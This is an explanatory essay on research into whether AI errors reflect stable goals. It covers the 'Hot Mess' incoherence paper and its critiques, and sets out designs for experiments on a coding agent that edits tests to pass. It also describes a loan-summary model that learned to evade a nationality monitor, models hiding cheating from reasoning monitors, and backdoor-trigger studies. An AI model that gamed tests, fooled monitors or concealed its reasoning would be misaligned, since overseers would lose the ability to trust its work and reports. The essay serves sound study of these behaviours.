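Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 13. Its average answer is 3 too high, so its squared error is 9, all of it bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. Another model answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its squared error is also 9, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

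Someone could explain the first model's errors by saying that it wants the answer to be 13, but no single desired answer would explain the second model's errors. An agent with a stable goal may take a different route each time, like the driver on her way to the airport, but its results should vary less than its routes. If the results scatter across repeated attempts, a single unwanted goal is a poor explanation.

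Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The team usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning might only have reflected harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but almost as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

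The researchers concluded that capable AI systems working on complex tasks are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue an unwanted goal consistently. They made an exception for systems whose training rewards the wrong thing, where consistent errors could dominate. The agents in the July incident, which were so focused on their scores, may be an example.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper measures incoherence as the share of errors due to variance, regardless of how many errors there are. By this measure, a system that almost never fails could count as highly incoherent, and a rock is perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. The post also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that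 the experiments don't establish the conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

In a reply made on their behalf, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They had measured whether errors were consistent across runs, but had not studied whether errors within a single run fitted together.

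This limits what we can learn about purpose from the measure. A model might skilfully pursue a different unwanted goal in each of ten runs. Its goal would not be stable across the runs, but it would still be following a plan in each one.

Whether an AI system's behaviour looks purposeful also depends on what we record. Hägele and colleagues scored software repairs by which tests the repaired program passed. An agent that wanted to ruin a program could break a different part each time, and its test results would look scattered. An observer would see the consistency only by recording whether the program still worked.

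Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect few stable goals. Of all the ways a complicated system could change over time, almost none move steadily towards a fixed goal. The critical post replies that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet developers have trained models to do so.

### A coding agent that edits the test

Suppose researchers give a coding agent the same faulty program 100 times and tell it to make the program pass a test. The agent earns points if the test passes. In 88 runs it repairs the program, and in the other 12 it edits the test so that the faulty program passes.

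If each edit counts as an error of 1 and each honest repair as 0, the average error is 0.12. The squared bias is then 0.12², or 0.0144, and the variance is 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.1056, so the error-incoherence is 0.1056 / 0.12 = 0.88. In general, if a kind of misbehaviour occurs in a proportion p of runs, its error-incoherence is 1 − p, so any rare misbehaviour counts as mostly variance.

But the agent might have been aiming for the points in all 100 runs and edited the test only when its first repair failed. It would then have edited the test in pursuit of that goal, even though chance determined whether the first repair failed. The researchers can check this by comparing the runs in which the first repair failed with the rest.

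The researchers then run the task another 100 times, after telling the agent that the test no longer affects its score. If it now edits the test in only one run, the drop is unlikely to be luck, because a difference this large would occur only about once in 400 such experiments if the true rate hadn't changed. The natural explanation is that the agent had been editing the test to get the points. The announcement might also have made it more careful in general, so the researchers should do a third set of runs with an equally long message that doesn't change the scoring.

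If the agent edits the test in 11 runs, the points were probably not the reason. It may have read "make it pass" too literally, decided that the test was wrong, or picked up a habit from human programmers, who sometimes have good reason to change a test. It could also have had another goal, such as showing the user a successful result, or it might not have believed the announcement. A hundred runs are also too few to rule out a moderate change, since the true rate could have fallen by as much as about 10 percentage points or risen by as much as about 8.

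Suppose the points turn out to matter, and the researchers restore them but lock the test so that the agent can't edit it. If the agent then writes a program that works only on the test's examples, it has found another way to get the points, and a rule against editing tests would not have solved the problem. If it instead reports that it can't repair the program, the rule might have been enough.

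### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Giving an AI system the same task repeatedly shows how often it behaves surprisingly, which a single anecdote can't. But repetition doesn't show whether the behaviour comes from a goal or a habit, because a clockwork toy also repeats its movements.

Changing the incentives is usually better evidence, since a habit should survive the change, unlike a goal that depended on the incentive. But a trained reflex can also respond to incentives. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more likely.

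The researchers find the same uncertainty in a model that another group trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been working out how to fool the monitor, or just acquired a reflex for writing harsher summaries of some people. Similarly, the coding agent might merely have learned to behave differently when a prompt mentions its score. To test this, the researchers could convey the same change without using the word "score", in a situation unlike any in the agent's training.

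Rewording the instructions takes little effort, and it exposed the conflict behind the shutdown results. However, a model's obedience to a clearer instruction doesn't show why it behaved badly before, because both a confused model and one with a weak unwanted goal might obey.

Measurements of a model's internal activity could in principle detect a plan before the model acts on it, but according to Smith and his co-authors, it is hard to check that a detector works. Researchers need examples they know to be deceptive or honest, and they have few they can label with confidence. Some have trained models to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears and then looked for the internal signs. A detector that succeeds on these models may have learned to recognise an automatic response to the phrase, and it could miss a plan.

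Written reasoning is the most direct evidence of motive, and the account of the July incident depends heavily on it. But written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. Summerfield and his co-authors describe experiments in which models often used a hint without mentioning it, and others in which monitored models seem to have learned to keep their cheating out of their reasoning. Smith and colleagues considered written reasoning a sound guide to the models of 2025, but warned that it might not be enough for later ones.

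Researchers can check an AI system's written reasoning by using it to predict what the system will do next. If a coding agent writes in all 12 runs that it is changing the test to get the points, it should stop once it is told that the points no longer depend on the test. If it keeps changing the test just as often, either it did not believe what it was told or its stated reason was not the real one.
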